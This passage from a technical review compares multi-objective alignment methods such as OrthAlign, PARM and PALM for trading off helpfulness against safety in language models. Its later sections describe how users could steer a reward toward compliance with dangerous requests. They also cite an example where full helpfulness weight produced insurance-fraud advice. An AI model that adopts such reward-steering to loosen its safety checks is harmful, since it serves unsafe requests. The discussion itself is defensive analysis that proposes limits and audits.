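Evenly spaced weights can produce policies that give nearly identical responses. In a smaller test with one reward for answer quality and one for safety, the researchers asked the model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. Equal weights gave almost the same response as full weight on safety. PALM's weights, about 70% on quality and 30% on safety, gave a response that differed from those produced with full weight on either reward.

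### Separating the updates

Each of these methods assumes that improving one objective may cost another. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, try to reduce the conflict itself by training on one objective at a time and restricting how later training can change the model. After training for harmlessness, they apply singular value decomposition to the change in each weight matrix, which shows the directions that this training used most. When they train for helpfulness, they project each update onto directions that the earlier training barely used:

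$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = P\,\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} .$$

$P$ is the projection matrix. The researchers allow as many directions as they can without changing the reward on safety prompts by more than a set tolerance.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Adding OrthAlign to DPO raised the rate of harmless responses from 71.2% to 93.8% and the helpfulness win rate from 60.2% to 65.7%. OrthAlign made the conflict between objectives much smaller but didn't remove it. In a test that added truthfulness as a third objective, harmlessness was 91.3% with OrthAlign and 51.9% with ordinary DPO, but helpfulness was 68.8% and 72.9% respectively.

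The theory doesn't justify the claim that the method is guaranteed to eliminate conflict. It treats safety as a score where higher is better, and assumes the score has no slope and only upward curvature in the directions left for later training. Under that assumption, a small step can't reduce safety. But a model just trained for safety is probably near a peak, where the score curves downward. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

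OrthAlign and DRMs both use orthogonal directions, but a DRM's heads are orthogonal in embedding space, whereas OrthAlign separates changes to the language model's parameters. Training a model to score well on two orthogonal heads could still require conflicting parameter changes.

### What unsupervised components would need

The papers on these generation methods use named objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. None tests principal components or other unsupervised heads. The table shows what each method would need from the heads and the main difficulty in using a DRM.

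| Method | What it needs | Difficulty with a DRM's components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | A score for each finished response | Scores need consistent scaling |
| Merged policies | A policy trained on each head | 50 components would need 50 policies, or 100 with the negatives |
| PARM | The better response in each pair, according to each head | The reward model would have to learn many objectives at once |
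| MAESTRO | Scores during training and text that identifies each objective | Most components have no reliable name |
| PALM | Non-negative weights on a fairly small set of rewards | The worst-case size of the set grows exponentially with the number of heads |
| OrthAlign | Labelled pairs for each objective, in a fixed order | Users can't change the weights afterwards |

A DRM could supply labels for PARM or OrthAlign with little effort. For each training pair, the sign of $w_j\cdot z$ indicates which of the two responses component $j$ scores higher, so half a million pairs would give half a million labels per component. But any mistakes in the component would carry over to the labels, and someone would still have to decide which components were worth training on.

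A developer using MAESTRO could call the objectives "component 1" and "component 2" and let the policy learn what they mean from the rewards, but one ablation suggests that this might work less well. When Lee, Cho and Park removed the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt, the policy covered less of the extremes. The prompt still contained words such as "harmless" and "helpful", so removing those too could have a larger effect.

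PALM has an extension that avoids the exponential growth when users care about only a few rewards. Luo and colleagues found that the weights for some categories were spread across all 100 heads, so a DRM may not meet that condition. It might be easier to first combine the components into one reward direction for each of many users, then train policies for a few typical directions.

A further problem for reinforcement learning would be that the prompt can affect a component's score much more than differences between responses do. Algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt would largely remove the prompt's effect.

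If someone can describe what the user wants, the developer may not need reward heads at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, score a response by how likely the language model is to write it with and without a written preference $p$ in the prompt. Leaving out an optional discount for later tokens, the score is

$$S = (1-\lambda)\log\pi(y\mid x) + \lambda\log\pi(y\mid x,p).$$

Suppose response A has a log-probability of −40 without the preference in the prompt and −42 with it, while response B has −45 and −43. At $\lambda=1$, which uses only the prompt with the preference, A scores higher (−42 against −43). At $\lambda=2$, B scores higher (−41 against −44), because adding the preference makes B more likely and A less likely. The developer can adjust this one weight without training, but the method can't use a preference that shows only in someone's choices and hasn't been put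 into words.

### Rewarding something harmful by accident

A developer who optimises an unnamed head may not know what the language model is learning to do, so Luo and colleagues call for thorough evaluation before deployment. Each component also has a negative head, so if a component scores refusals of dangerous requests highly, its negative scores compliance highly. A user could move weight onto that negative head deliberately, by labelling the unsafe response as better in a few pairs, or accidentally, by disliking unnecessary refusals.

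Lee and colleagues discuss deliberate misuse of HyRe and suggest filtering the labelled examples for harmful content, limiting the kinds of feedback that users can give, and keeping a record of the examples and weights. These measures would help with a DRM too, but a record of weights is less informative when the heads have no names, because an auditor who sees a large weight on component 9 still doesn't know what kind of responses the user will get.

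The developer can instead test the combined reward without naming its parts, by adapting it to a user's tastes and checking whether it still ranks safe responses above unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues report accuracy in each category only with weights adapted to that category, so their results don't show what happens to safety when a DRM adapts to humour. Testing this with the existing heads would be simple.

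The risk also depends on how hard the developer optimises. Best-of-n with a small batch can choose only from responses that the original language model was already fairly likely to write. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further, towards text unlike anything in the preference data. A developer therefore has good reason to read the highest-scoring responses from a large batch, including responses to dangerous requests, before training the model on a head's scores.

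### Weights or limits

Zhou and colleagues argue that a single score is appropriate only when the objectives are measurable, comparable and stable across contexts, and when trading one for another is legitimate. Humour and brevity may meet these conditions. When safety, privacy or truthfulness doesn't, as is sometimes the case, Zhou and colleagues treat it as a constraint.

Suppose response D scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, while response E scores 5 and 8. If the two weights sum to 1, D has the higher weighted sum whenever the weight on helpfulness is above 0.6. If the developer instead requires a safety score of at least 6, the user's weights apply only to responses that meet it, so D can't be chosen at any weighting. If no response passes, the system can refuse or ask for clarification, which Zhou and colleagues want systems to treat as ordinary options.

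One of PARM's examples shows what can happen when there is no limit on the weights. The prompt was a request for ways to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, the guided model's response included advice to exaggerate claims and create a fake identity. The method worked as designed, but few providers would want to let users choose that setting.

When policies can mix responses freely, maximising helpfulness subject to a minimum average safety score is usually equivalent to maximising a weighted sum with the right weight on safety. However, the minimum determines that weight, so users can't lower the weight themselves. A minimum average still allows a few very dangerous responses among many safe ones, whereas a minimum for each response rules them out, provided the safety scores are accurate.

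A safety limit requires a reliable safety score whose absolute level is meaningful, and a DRM doesn't provide one. The prompt shifts each component's scores, so a cutoff of 6 could be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. A provider could instead use a separate safety classifier, or a head trained on safety ratings, to rule out unacceptable responses, and use the DRM only to choose among the rest. The classifier's mistakes would still matter, since a strict cutoff can also block harmless answers.
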